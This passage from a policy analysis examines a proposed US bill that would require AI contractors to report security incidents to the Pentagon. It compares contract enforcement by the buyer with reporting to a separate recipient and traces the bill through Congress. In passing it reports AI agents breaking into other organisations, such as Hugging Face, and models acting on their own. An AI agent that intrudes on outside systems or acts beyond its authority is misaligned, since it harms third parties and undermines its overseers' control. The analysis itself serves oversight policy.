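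The summer's incidents illustrate the deadlines. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it would have had to tell the Pentagon by July 23 or July 27, depending on how the regulations classified the attack. It had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If it had judged the breach material that day, the Pentagon would have heard by August 19, three weeks before Australia did. But the bill would let the company decide when a problem becomes material, and it wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

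### What the buyer could enforce

The bill's main attraction is the size of the penalty a buyer can impose. Vincent and The Vanguard USA don't specify a fine, but a company that broke the rules could lose its contract, and a knowingly false certification might expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses.

This could change a developer's decision about whether to report candidly. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of retaliation costing $2 billion gave a developer an expected loss of $20 million from reporting. Suppose a developer that stayed silent had a one-in-five chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine would add $200,000 to the expected cost of silence, which is too little to matter. Losing a $100 million contract would add $20 million, enough to offset the expected loss from retaliation.

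That estimate assumes the contract is actually worth $100 million. The Pentagon had visibly committed only about $2 million to each developer it signed with in 2025, though each contract allowed for $200 million. All four of those contracts would qualify if the regulations counted ceilings, but perhaps none would qualify based on the 2025 award alone if they counted committed money. A developer would probably fear losing future classified work more than losing its current payments.

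The Pentagon's other advantage is access to military networks, where state regulators can't see what happens. California's law doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, but the Pentagon can write a reporting duty into that contract and send someone with a clearance to check. It can also ask for repairs that leave the model in use, so enforcement need not make the model much less useful to it. In the example, if a repair reduced the value of the department's own use by 20 instead of 150, the department would demand the repair when the risk passed 1.2 percent.

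Congress has already begun work on such rules. The defense authorization law for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys and put them into its contract rules. In *CMMC For AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects these standards to influence security standards well beyond the military, because so many companies sell to the Pentagon. LawAI, a research institute, notes that the same law requires a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon already uses. This should help the Pentagon judge what its suppliers report.

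### What the buyer might overlook

The bill's stated purpose is to protect the department's own "systems, missions, personnel, operations, and supply chains." Banks's other statements have the same emphasis. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes an October letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director in which Banks warned that a malicious employee could steal model weights or plant a back door in software that American forces use. In the same letter, he called on the department to obtain information from developers about their existing defenses.

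These dangers are serious, and a customer has good reason to care about them. But an official who applied that purpose literally would give little or no weight to the risk a model posed to a hospital, unless the hospital belonged to the military. The department alone would also decide what counts as concerning. After the department's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might wonder whether "concerning" could include a model's refusal to help with surveillance.

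The copies to Congress would reduce this risk a little. But they appear to cover only the 72-hour notices, so a report that a model had acted on its own might go no further than the department that uses the model. Two simple amendments would extend the rule to the seven-day reports and send copies to CAISI.

The bill also wouldn't cover companies that don't sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations, but only OpenAI was clearly still supplying frontier models to the department. Anthropic might remain covered because of its 2025 contract, and Meta probably wouldn't be covered unless it had other large defense contracts for AI. A developer that found the duties too heavy could stop bidding for contracts, and would then not have to report to the department.

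### Where the bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee received the bill, but no vote on it has been reported. Its best chance of passing may be as part of the annual defense authorization act. In an interview for Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described working on legislation in that act that would make AI contractors report insider threats. It isn't clear whether he meant this bill or a separate provision.

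In June, the House had a milder version to consider, an amendment by Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, that would direct the Pentagon to issue security guidance to AI contractors and report to Congress by July 2028. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) specified that no contractor would have to follow the guidance, and it included no duty to report incidents.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the act also included a program to track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The same bill would create a framework for deploying new models faster. Holmström and Milgrom would expect the work of speeding up deployment to crowd out the work of tracking and fixing problems if the same officials had to do both.

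The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version stalled that month. Greenberg Traurig reports that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected it to be settled alongside defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding for the department runs out on December 11. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors must start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

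### Which harms each approach handles

The table applies the threshold example to both approaches, with the same numbers as before. It assumes the separate recipient has the power to act and the staff to understand the report. A lower percentage means the recipient acts on a smaller risk.

| Harm | Recipient that doesn't use the model | Customer that enforces through its contract |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or sabotage that threatens the customer, with a repair that doesn't reduce its use | 1% | 0.4% |
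| Failure that threatens the customer's own systems, where it must stop using the model | 1% | 1% |
| Harm to outsiders, which the customer counts in full | 1% | 2.5% |
| Harm to outsiders, which the customer counts at half | 1% | 5% |
| Surveillance that gives the customer three-quarters of what the public loses | 1% | 10% |
| Failure on a classified network that only the customer sees | Doesn't act, because it doesn't know | 1% |
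| Danger from a developer that doesn't sell to the government | 1% | Has no contract to enforce |

In the first row, the customer weights the loss at 2.5 times the normal level and gives up none of its own use, so it is stricter than the neutral recipient. The Banks–Gillibrand bill addresses roughly this situation, and the customer's strictness here is a good reason to let the Pentagon set security terms for its suppliers. The bill would do much less about surveillance or harm to outsiders, where a separate recipient has the largest advantage.

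The two approaches can work together if both bodies receive the same reports and either can act. The customer would handle theft and failures on classified networks, while the separate recipient would handle harms to outsiders and developers with no government contracts. Developers would face two sets of questions, and an overcautious agency could restrict a model that the other considered safe. A shared reporting form would reduce the duplication. To limit unnecessary restrictions, the law could let either body impose a short pause but require both to agree to a longer one. However, the customer could then veto the longer pauses, which it is most likely to resist.
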